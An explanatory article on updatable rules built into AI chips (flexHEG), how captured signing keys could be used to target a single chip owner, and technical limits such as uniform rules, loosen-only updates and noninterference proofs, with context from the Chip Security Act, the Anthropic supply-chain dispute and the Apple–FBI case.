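# Limits built into AI chips to stop policy updates from singling out owners

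## How updatable rules on AI chips work, and how they could be turned on one owner

AI chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of these chips, and few firms can supply them, so some researchers have proposed building rules about AI into the chips themselves. Such a chip would check computations against the rules and block any that broke them. Because the rules might need to change after the chip is sold, it would also accept updates through signed messages, much as a phone accepts new software from its manufacturer.

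The fullest proposal for updatable rules on AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple conceived it, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. The design gives a great deal of power to whoever can sign updates to the chip's rules. A government or company that controls the signing keys could use them against a rival firm or a foreign customer. One possible defence is an update limit, a check built into the chip that rejects certain updates, particularly those that single out one owner, even when they carry valid signatures.

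### The parts of the design

The central component is the guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction and can stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the data centre's network, because most traffic between servers already runs through that controller and a third party can replace it. They want the guarantee processor's design to be open source so that people who distrust the manufacturer can look for back doors.

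A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, sensors set off a mechanism that wipes the secret keys inside. Some versions would also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism, which is meant to protect against thieves, separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use it as a remote kill switch.

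The chip uses one of its secret keys to sign statements about itself, called attestations, which show which firmware (the low-level program built into a device) and which rules it is running. An outsider can verify the signature with a matching public key. Guarantee processors could also sign statements about the work done, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the model.

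The ruleset is the program and settings that the guarantee processor uses to decide what to allow. A cap on training is the standard example. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations that every contributing chip has performed, and attaches it to the data it sends on. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each source. Recording each source separately prevents double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and passes it back, a single running total would come to 5,000, while the logs give the correct total of 3,000. Once the total reaches the cap, the guarantee processor blocks further work. The calculation does not depend on who owns the chips, and the log identifies each source by a session number that its guarantee processor generates at start-up.

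Petrie and colleagues also describe a version without enforcement, in which chips only attest and never block anything. They argue that it would give states no coercive power they lack today. Updates that target one owner become a danger when the ruleset can stop a computation.

### Why the rules can change

Petrie and colleagues want governments to be able to update the rules because they consider the dangers they have in mind, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons or AI systems escaping human control, speculative to various degrees. Governments could then fit the rules to whichever risks prove real. For example, a cap on the size of training operations might make sense at first, but if later research showed that some ways of training are much safer than others, a rule about training methods would work better. With fixed rules, outdated restrictions would pile up, and states would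 have to negotiate a new treaty for each new problem. Security flaws in the guarantee processor's own software would also require updates.

Replacing the hardware would be a slow way to make such corrections. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old one in frontier AI work, on top of one to four years to change the designs. A bad rule built permanently into the chips could therefore stay in force for up to about eight years.

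Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the price. Whoever sets the rules, they write, can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

### One update, from signature to expiry

In a hypothetical example, five governments hold the signing keys for a fleet, meaning all the chips that accept updates signed with those keys. Any three of them can approve an update. The current ruleset, version 7, blocks training runs above 10^26 operations. Three of the governments want version 8, which lowers the limit to 10^25.

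Each of the three key holders computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of the new file and signs the hash with a private key. The file and its signatures then go out to the chip owners.

On each chip the guarantee processor computes the same fingerprint and works through the signatures. In the pseudocode that Petrie and Aarne give for this step, it skips any signer missing from its stored list and any signer it has already counted. It tests each remaining signature against that signer's public key and accepts the file once the count reaches the required number, k. Write A for the list of authorised signers, H(u) for the fingerprint of update u, and s_i and p_i for the signature and public key of signer i. The chip accepts u when

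|{ i ∈ A : s_i is a valid signature on H(u) under p_i }| ≥ k.

This condition checks the update's contents only through the fingerprint, which proves that the file is the one the signers approved. No step examines what the new rules do, so an approved file that names a company passes just as one that changes a single number does.

Petrie and Aarne also want rollback protection, which compares the new version number with one in secure memory so that an owner can't reinstall an older, laxer ruleset. They suggest that the number of signatures required could depend on the change, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and fewer signatures for moving a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of signers or k. In the invented fleet, three governments could therefore sign an update that lets one of them act alone from then on.

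Getting the update installed is a separate problem. If the chips only attest, owners can install new versions when they like, because each attestation shows which version is running. But if the chips enforce the rules, an owner facing a stricter rule would not install the update. Petrie and Aarne's solution is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission that a chip needs to keep running. Each licence would state the lowest ruleset version it covers. Once new licences require version 8, a chip still on version 7 runs only until its current licence ends. Licences can be delivered through any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could receive them.

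Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip's rules expire after about three months, an interval that later updates could shorten or lengthen. A chip that has not been updated by then would either stop or fall back on a guaranteed minimum, a short list of computations that it always permits.

### Rules for everyone and measures against one

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rulesets from discretionary enforcement mechanisms. A ruleset "would generally be the same for everyone", so the people who set it could not easily exert arbitrary power over any particular actor. Discretionary mechanisms require an authority's approval before a chip may do certain things, and they can target a specific device or owner. They are needed because some misconduct never shows up on the chip. For example, a developer might fail a safety audit, and the regulator would then decline to renew its operating licence.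 Location restrictions are also discretionary. The restricted chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, called a landmark, and the delay in the reply shows roughly how far away the chip is. Whoever runs the landmarks decides which places are permitted, and can shut down a single chip by ignoring its signals. Anonymous signals or landmarks run by several states would make that harder.

The word "generally" describes how Petrie and colleagues expect key holders to write rulesets, but the signature check does not enforce this. Dalrymple's original concept included a safeguard: each ruleset would restrict what later rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues dropped it as probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

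To illustrate what each kind of control would allow, suppose a cloud company called Halden owns 30,000 of the two million chips in a fleet, and a government that wants to ruin it has gained control of enough keys to approve updates and issue licences. Using the keys this way, for the holder's own power instead of their stated purpose, is called capture.

The government signs a version of the ruleset that contains a list of 30,000 chip identity numbers. Chips on the list may not run training that uses more than 10^22 operations, while all others keep the old limit of 10^26. Every chip in the fleet installs the same file and attests to the same version, but only Halden's business stops. Comparing version numbers across the fleet would not reveal the list, though anyone able to read the file could find it.

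With a discretionary mechanism, the government has even less to do. It can let Halden's licences expire, and the chips will stop working within three months. There is no new code for anyone to inspect, and officials can blame the failure to renew on a backlog.

Petrie and colleagues' main protection against abuse is to require approval from several major states, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. It would do much less to protect an owner whom all the signers dislike, or one too small for any of them to defend. The identity list also works only if someone knows which chips belong to Halden. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations, so the key holders might well know this.

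### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip in use today enforces updatable rules of this kind, but some of the technology needed is already common. Many devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, offers a form of attestation, but in April 2025 it covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A flexHEG prototype that measures power use also existed by then. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They described a $10 million to $100 million development programme and thought deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. Even the simpler task of checking where a chip is remained a proposal in September 2026, when *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,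 assessed its viability.

Location checks are nevertheless close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling advanced chips to China, was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the committee's approval to 26 March 2026 and estimates that the bill would cost about $12 million through 2031 if Congress appropriates the money.

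Its supporters then turned to the annual defence bill. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills. As of 5 December the act is not law. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days, and its wording may differ from earlier drafts.

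The most detailed guide to the contents is the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would location signals exchanged with a landmark server or a trusted company's attestation that it can account for all its chips (a written assurance from the company, unlike a chip's signed statement). The Commerce Department would choose among them, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out about the committee's version. Rehman, who claims no legal experience,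 also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips out before the inspectors came.

People disagree about whether the location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

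Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area). It does not ban such mechanisms either, and a neighbouring clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. The text also does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States.

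The act would therefore produce chips whose location someone can check, but which have no ruleset that blocks computations. Two provisions still matter for an owner worried about being singled out. The Secretary may require mechanisms that differ "by geographical region and by party", so the law would not require equal treatment of owners even at this early stage. The Secretary may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, the information a key holder would need to compile a list like the one in the Halden example.

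## Stating what an update must never be able to do

The designer of an update limit has to start with a list of the acts it must stop. Listing "abuse of the keys" would not help, because whether a measure against one company is abuse depends on what the officials intended and how serious the danger was, and a chip has no evidence about either. In 2026, two American federal courts had such evidence about measures against the AI company Anthropic and still disagreed.

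### The dispute over Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for defence work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

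The government argues that it cannot depend on a supplier it does not trust. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department of War "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He held that it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology, and that Hegseth had broken neither the supply chain law nor the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the lack of trust in the vendor could justify labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk (Bloomberg Government,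 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The district court in California had ruled the other way on 27 August, in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access its models once they were running in a national-security system. The judge also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designations, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and afterwards the department kept negotiating a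 contract with the company. The judge accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

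The government acted through its contracts and its power over contractors, and had no means of stopping the chips on which Anthropic trains its models. A government that held the keys to those chips could have stopped them. The courts might then have been too slow to help. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and did not rule until September.

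An update limit would act sooner, when the chip receives the update, but it can't take account of the reasons for an update. The list of forbidden acts can therefore include only acts that a chip can recognise from the form of an update or the absence of a licence. The limit will block those acts even when there are good reasons for them.

### Five ways to single out an owner

The possible acts are easier to compare in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000,000 chips and ten owners. Each owner keeps all its chips in one cluster, a connected group that can work on a single job.

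| Owner | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (thousands) | 240 | 190 | 150 | 120 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The current ruleset lets every owner run training jobs of up to 10^25 operations, and each chip needs an operating licence. One key holder controls enough signatures to pass any update and wants to throttle C. There are five ways to go about it:

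- Naming C in a rule. A new ruleset lists the identity numbers of C's 150,000 chips and caps training on them at 10^22 operations.
- Sending C a different update. The key holder signs two files, both called version 8, and gives the stricter one only to C. Neither file mentions an owner.
- Proxy targeting, which means singling out C through a neutral-looking feature that only C has. A new ruleset caps training at 10^22 operations in any cluster with more than 120,000 and fewer than 190,000 chips. D and B fall just outside the range, so the rule affects nobody but C.
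- Withholding permission. The key holder stops renewing C's operating licences. No update is necessary.
- Selective loosening, which means relaxing limits for favoured owners only. A new ruleset raises the cap to 10^26 operations for everyone except C. C can still do all it could before, but its rivals can now put ten times as much computation into a model.

An update could also single out an owner through a proxy other than cluster size. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG study, warn that a voting majority could throttle a type of chip or AI model that one state mainly uses. They suggest the majority might do this because of a political disagreement or to force the leading AI state to share its technology.

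They also describe how a signer could use different updates to favour itself. Suppose that all the signers agree on a stricter ruleset, but a single signature is enough to extend the old one's validity. One signer could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old ruleset in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

### Exact definitions of the limits

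Three limits might stop these acts: uniform rules, loosen-only updates and a guaranteed minimum. Aarne and Petrie discuss such limits only in words, so the formal definitions below and the results derived from them are not theirs.

Let x be a full description of a computation, including the program, its data, the number and model of the chips, the connections between them and the speed at which they run. (With speed in the description, slowing a job down counts as blocking the full-speed version.) Let c stand for the identity numbers of the particular chips that do the work, and w for their owner. A ruleset R answers "allow" or "block" for each combination of the three. R is uniform if

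R(x, c, w) = R(x, c′, w′)

for every computation x, all sets of chips c and c′ that fit the description, and all owners w and w′. In other words, the answer for a given computation stays the same however someone reassigns the chips among the owners.

The definition has to test changes to the chips as well as to the owner's name. If it changed only the name, a ruleset that blocks C's chips by listing their identity numbers would pass, because each listed chip gets the same answer whoever owns it. That ruleset fails when C's job moves to 150,000 of A's chips, because it then allows the job it had blocked.

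A key holder can use any feature in the description x as a proxy for the owner, so the choice of what x includes matters a great deal. Leaving out cluster size would block the rule aimed at clusters of C's size, but it would also prevent useful provisions, such as an exemption for clusters too small to be dangerous.

For loosen-only updates, write P_w(R) for the set of computations that ruleset R allows owner w to run. An update from R to R′ is loosen-only if

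P_w(R) ⊆ P_w(R′) for every owner w.

The new set of permissions includes everything in the old one, so the update can add permissions but can't remove any. However many such updates follow, every owner can still run anything the original ruleset allowed.

A guaranteed minimum is a set of computations M such that

M ⊆ P_w(R) for every owner w and every ruleset R that the chip will accept.

The chip must also run anything in M when it has no valid licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that M could include any computation in a sufficiently small cluster whose connection to the outside is too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. M could also include specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Petrie and colleagues compare this minimum to a bill of rights.

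The protection could be weak for a large owner. If M covered clusters of up to 1,000 chips, C could still use all its hardware by dividing it into 150 such clusters, but could no longer train a model on more than 1,000 chips at a time.

### Which limit stops which act

The table applies the definitions to the five acts.

| Act | Uniform rule | Loosen-only update | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
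| Naming C in a rule | Stops it | Stops new restrictions on C | Limits the damage |
| Sending C a different update | Stops it only if chips can confirm that the whole fleet received the same file | Stops a stricter file for C, but not a looser file for the others | Limits the damage |
| Proxy targeting | Does not stop it | Stops new restrictions on C | Limits the damage |
| Withholding permission | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Limits the damage |
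| Selective loosening | Stops it if the rule names owners or chips, but not if it uses a proxy | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

Uniformity alone is not enough, because a uniform rule can still single out an owner by proxy. The rule against clusters of between 120,000 and 190,000 chips depends only on x, so it satisfies the definition of uniformity, but it still reduces C's largest training run by a factor of 1,000.

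A loosen-only limit is not enough on its own, because an update can put C at a disadvantage to other owners without removing any of C's permissions. If the key holder raises the cap for the other nine owners by name, P_w grows for each of them and stays the same for C, so every chip accepts the update.

A chip could enforce both limits together, but a key holder could still get around them. Suppose a new ruleset raises the cap to 10^26 operations for clusters of at most 120,000 or at least 190,000 chips, and leaves it at 10^25 for sizes in between. This ruleset is uniform because it depends on x alone, and loosen-only because it forbids nothing that the old one allowed, yet C is the only owner that gains nothing from it.

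Under the combination, C could escape the lower cap by disconnecting 30,000 chips, a fifth of its cluster, which would bring it down to 120,000 and qualify it for the higher cap. The key holder could not respond by moving the range, because the chips would reject any update that withdrew a permission already given to clusters of that size. With uniformity alone, the next update could deny the higher cap to clusters of almost any size C chose. C would be safe only if its cluster were exactly the same size as another owner's, so that any rule based on size would hurt them both. Real cases would be harder to recognise than this one, since rules written in good faith may also refer to cluster size.

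Withholding permission gets past both limits because the chip receives no update to examine. Of the three limits, only the guaranteed minimum helps C when its licences lapse, and it covers only the computations in M.

### Limiting who may sign and limiting what they may sign

The flexHEG design relies mainly on signatures from several major states or groups of states. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all of these approvers must sign each update, so each has a veto. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows decisions and gives more power to the approver most willing to tolerate risk, because that approver can block any new restriction.

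The main alternative is to have states vote on updates. If they hold 100 votes in total and an update needs 67 to pass, a state needs at least 34 to block it alone. The other states could combine to outvote any state with fewer. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

A veto protects a company only if an approver is willing to use it on the company's behalf. If C's own government wants to throttle it, the other approvers may see no reason to use up political goodwill defending a foreign firm.

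With a limit on content, the chip checks what a new ruleset would do and rejects any forbidden change, however many valid signatures it carries. If all five governments sign the list of C's identity numbers, a chip that accepts only uniform rules still rejects it. It would do so even if a terrorist group had taken control of C and all five governments had excellent reasons to act.

Aarne and Petrie give an argument for leaving such power with the signers. Some people might want a supermajority to be able to act against a single state, for instance to stop it from using AI to gain too much power over the others. States might agree to this in advance if each was unsure enough whether it would be the target. The argument is weaker for companies, because a state that joins accepts the risk in return for a vote, while C has no vote and took no part in the agreement.

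The two kinds of limit work best together. A content limit can rule out a few acts absolutely, and the signature requirement leaves all other decisions to the signers, including whether a proposed cap is sensible.

### Whether chips can enforce neutrality

Dalrymple (2025), the strongest advocate of content limits, said in *flexHEG*, a talk given that February, that updates should be able to "irreversibly restrict the set of potential future policies". Authorities could then make believable promises never to use the chips for certain purposes. Dalrymple also wanted owners to be able to trust that the hardware would stop computations only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut down someone's operation. Disclosure alone would not protect C, because the key holder could publish a policy listing C's chips and then enforce it. An irreversible restriction could protect C if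 the signers adopted it before they had a reason to target anyone.

Petrie and colleagues, a group that includes Dalrymple, see "little guarantee" that people with the power to set the rules would adopt limits on their own power. They also describe the technical work as difficult. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, precise definitions, written in that language, of whatever they wanted to forbid, and a bottom layer of firmware that no update could alter. The language would have to be general enough to express future rules, yet simple enough for people to reason about what a rule could do.

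Aarne and Petrie write that if chips could rule out abusive updates, more states might accept majority voting without a veto. But they doubt that anyone can specify neutrality precisely enough. They give the requirement that future rulesets not advantage or disadvantage particular states as an example of a restriction that is hard to write down.

That restriction is about effects, and almost every rule affects owners unequally. A cap of 10^25 operations matters more to A, with 240,000 chips, than to J, with 20,000. A chip that rejected every unequal effect would reject ordinary caps, so somebody would have to decide which inequalities were acceptable. Uniformity, as defined above, is a much weaker requirement because it restricts only the information that a rule may use, which engineers can specify. Aarne and Petrie's doubt is therefore a serious objection to the claim that chips can stop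 proxy targeting, but a weaker objection to a limit that only keeps identity numbers and owners' names out of the rules. They also consider loosen-only updates relatively more feasible, though allowing only those updates would prevent governments from adding restrictions when new evidence of danger appeared.

### Chips that only verify

A third option avoids the problem by giving up enforcement and using the chips only for attestation. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably the best way to achieve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea, perhaps with binding commitments added. An owner who makes a binding commitment places its own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and can't lift it early, so the owner still decides whether to accept restrictions.

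If the fleet worked this way, none of the five acts could stop C's computations. C would always know what it was proving, and could refuse an unlawful demand for proof. A government could still punish C by other means, such as fines, export bans or the kind of exclusion from contracts that Anthropic faced.

The obvious objection is that states might break an agreement that nothing enforces. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states. Each state gets a value of 1 if both keep the agreement and W if it wins an unrestricted race to develop AI, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let p be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first state to break the agreement would win if no catastrophe happened. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

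W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, the agreement holds while q stays below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification tends to keep q near 0.5, because a state that detects a violation can immediately drop the restrictions too. When q is 0.5, breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.68. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way round them could build a longer lead while its rival was still working out how to free its own chips.

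The result depends heavily on W, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold for q falls to 0.56, and even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile. Verification also carries the risk that, if the agreement collapsed, every state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips that it could immediately use for prohibited work.

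The model also depends on violators caring about retaliation. Petrie and colleagues want the option of enforcement partly because terrorist organisations may not care about punishment and powerful states may be able to resist it. A government that worries mainly about those groups will probably want chips that can block computations, and owners of such chips would still need protection against updates aimed at them.

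## Making every chip run the same rule without regard to its owner

To enforce a uniform rule, a chip has to keep the ruleset from reading anything that reveals who owns the chip. A key holder could still send one owner a stricter file than everybody else's, so the chip also has to check that its ruleset is the one the rest of the fleet received. The 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI involved both problems, because the FBI wanted firmware that named one phone and went only to that phone.

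### Firmware for a single iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and investigators seized an iPhone that one of them had used. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. But the FBI did not have the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

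On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* suggested that Apple sign a special software file and load it into the phone's memory. The file would bypass the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically and remove any added delay between guesses. Apple was to code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it "would only load and execute" on that phone.

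*Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply* (2016), by an FBI engineer, describes how Apple's update system already tied each installation to a single phone. Before an iPhone installs a new operating system, it sends Apple's server its 64-bit identity number, fingerprints of the software and a single-use random number, which prevents anyone from reinstalling an old version. The server signs a package containing all three, and the phone installs it only if the identity number and random number match its own. Changing the identity number would invalidate Apple's signature, so the file the FBI requested could not have run on any other phone.

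Perino gave this as a reason not to fear the software. Apple argued that the software would create a back door to all such phones, which other people could exploit. The courts never settled the matter. On 28 March the government announced that it had got into the phone without Apple, and the judge withdrew the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

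Signing updates for one AI chip at a time would make it easy to target an owner. The key holders would routinely produce a separate package for each of C's 150,000 chips, and nobody else could test those packages on their own chips. A designer who wants uniformity has to keep the chip's identity out of both the signature and the rules.

### What a rule may read

Petrie and Aarne list what a guarantee processor could measure: the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions it receives, network traffic, performance counters and power use. All of these describe the computation. The guarantee processor can also read facts about the chip itself, and a designer has to decide which of them the ruleset may read. The choices in the table follow from the definition of a uniform rule and are not Petrie and Aarne's.

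| Input | How a rule could use it against C | What the ruleset should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | List C's chips | Nothing |
| Attestation key | Use the public half, which is different on every chip, as a serial number | Nothing |
| Location | Block chips at the site of C's data centre | Nothing |
| Network address | Block the range of addresses assigned to C | Nothing |
| Clock | Block large jobs in the week when C plans to train a model | Time since the job began |
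| Cluster size | Block clusters of C's size | The number of chips |
| Workload | Recognise C's program or model from its exact contents | Measurements such as the number of operations |

Without access to a chip's location, a ruleset cannot set a stricter cap in one country than in another. Key holders who wanted different caps would have to use a discretionary mechanism. Network addresses are awkward to withhold because the network interface controller, the most likely place for the guarantee processor, handles them all the time. The designer would have to separate the part that moves the data from the part that runs the rules.

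The chip has to check the date to determine when a ruleset expires, but permanent firmware outside the ruleset can do this. If the key holders want a new cap to start on 1 July, the same firmware can read the start date from the release and switch rulesets on that date.

Some useful rules depend on the exact contents of a workload. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, a developer could hide the results of an earlier training run in data brought in from outside. One of their remedies is for an auditor to inspect the data and publish its hash, which can then be compared with the chip's log. The permanent firmware could make that comparison and pass the ruleset only one bit about the data, meaning "audited" or "not audited". An auditor could still harm C by refusing to inspect its data.

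The cluster size has to stay, despite the room it leaves for proxy targeting, which needs a separate test.

A few less obvious inputs are also dangerous. If the ruleset could read a chip's operating licence, officials could mark C's licences and write a rule that blocks any chip with the mark. A separate settings file could serve the same purpose, so the settings have to be part of the release that every chip receives. Memory that persists between jobs is also a risk, because a rule could record that a chip once belonged to a cluster of 150,000 and restrict that chip from then on.

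Even physical measurements can identify a chip. Petrie and Aarne describe physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a secret key from small manufacturing differences between chips. A rule given fine enough measurements might recognise a chip in the same way, without reading its serial number. The flexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution, so a designer would want to round these readings before passing them to the ruleset.

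### A rule language with no word for the owner

In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, an update is a firmware file. Firmware can normally read whatever the processor can, including the serial number. A designer can prevent this by dividing the software into permanent firmware, which holds the keys and takes the measurements, and a ruleset, which is a short text in a restricted language that the firmware interprets.

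For each job the firmware fills in a record with a fixed set of entries, such as the total operations, the number of chips and the speed of the connections between them. The ruleset can compare these entries with numbers and combine the results, and it must end with "allow" or "block". Version 8 from the earlier example would need only one line:

`block if total_operations > 10^25`

Nobody could write the list of C's chips in this language, because it has no word for a serial number. The firmware checks each update and rejects it if it contains anything outside the language. The language also has no loops, so every rule reaches an answer. A rule that ran forever would block a job without reporting the block.

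The restriction could prevent useful rules from being written. Suppose researchers find that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is more dangerous than other training. A rule about it would need an entry in the record that says whether a job uses reinforcement learning, and the designer may not have provided one. Petrie and Aarne hope to recognise such features from a compute graph, a log of every mathematical operation and every transfer of data. Giving rulesets the whole graph would make the language far more useful, but the more a rule can express about computations, the more ways it has to single out an owner. C's programs, for example, probably have peculiarities that a detailed graph would expose.

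### Proving that identity makes no difference

The restricted language helps only if the record itself contains no trace of the owner. Computer scientists call the required property noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computers with several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does changes what the other can observe. Let s be any sequence of commands, let s∖G be the same sequence with group G's commands deleted, and let out(s) be what the other group observes after s. Group G does not interfere if

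out(s) = out(s∖G) for every s.

On an AI chip, the thing that must have no influence is the chip's identity. Let F(x, c, w) be the record that the permanent firmware produces for computation x on chips c belonging to owner w. The firmware has the required property if

F(x, c, w) = F(x, c′, w′)

for all owners and all sets of chips that fit the description x. The ruleset's answer depends only on the record, so if the records are equal, the answers are equal too. Engineers would therefore need to prove the property once, for the permanent firmware, and every later ruleset in the restricted language would be uniform automatically.

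An information-flow check is one way to prove it. The checking program labels the serial number, the keys and similar data as identifying, then follows the labels through the code. Any value calculated from labelled data gets a label, and so does any value that the code sets after testing labelled data. The second condition catches code like this:

1. Set `flag` to 0.
2. If the serial number is on the list, set `flag` to 1.
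3. Write `flag` into the record.

The code never copies the serial number into the record, but `flag` depends on the serial number, so the check labels `flag` and rejects the firmware. The check would also reject some harmless code, such as a program that reads the serial number and multiplies it by zero. Engineers can rewrite such code, which adds little work because they prove the firmware only once. The proof also has to cover delays and stored data, since the firmware could otherwise slow C's chips down while filling in identical records.

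Testing could not replace the proof. A tester could run the same job under two identity numbers and compare the answers. But if the numbers are 64 bits long, as on an iPhone, a tester who picked them at random would hit one of C's 150,000 about once in 120 trillion tries.

Proofs of this kind are plausible for small programs. Dalrymple points to a 2013–2017 project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed engineers can build software without exploitable bugs. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on the small controllers inside Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified, meaning checked by mathematical proof. Such proofs don't cover physical attacks, so someone who can alter the hardware may still be able to change what the firmware reads.

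### Why the chip still needs a unique key

If every chip had the same attestation key, a thief who extracted it from one chip could forge statements for the whole fleet. Each chip therefore needs its own key, but the ruleset must not be able to read it. The designer can put the key in a separate circuit that receives the ruleset's hash and results, signs them and sends the statement out of the chip without returning anything to the ruleset. This is compatible with noninterference, which lets the rules influence what the chip signs as long as the chip's identity doesn't influence the rules.

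Ignoring the owner is harder when chips form a cluster, because they have to identify one another. Petrie and Aarne's procedure begins with a list of device identity numbers. Each guarantee processor then encrypts a temporary key with the public key of every chip it will send data to. In one version, the processor gets those public keys from an outside governance system, which can approve or block the connection. Someone who captured that system could block connections between C's chips, leaving C with 150,000 separate processors even though every chip ran the same rules.

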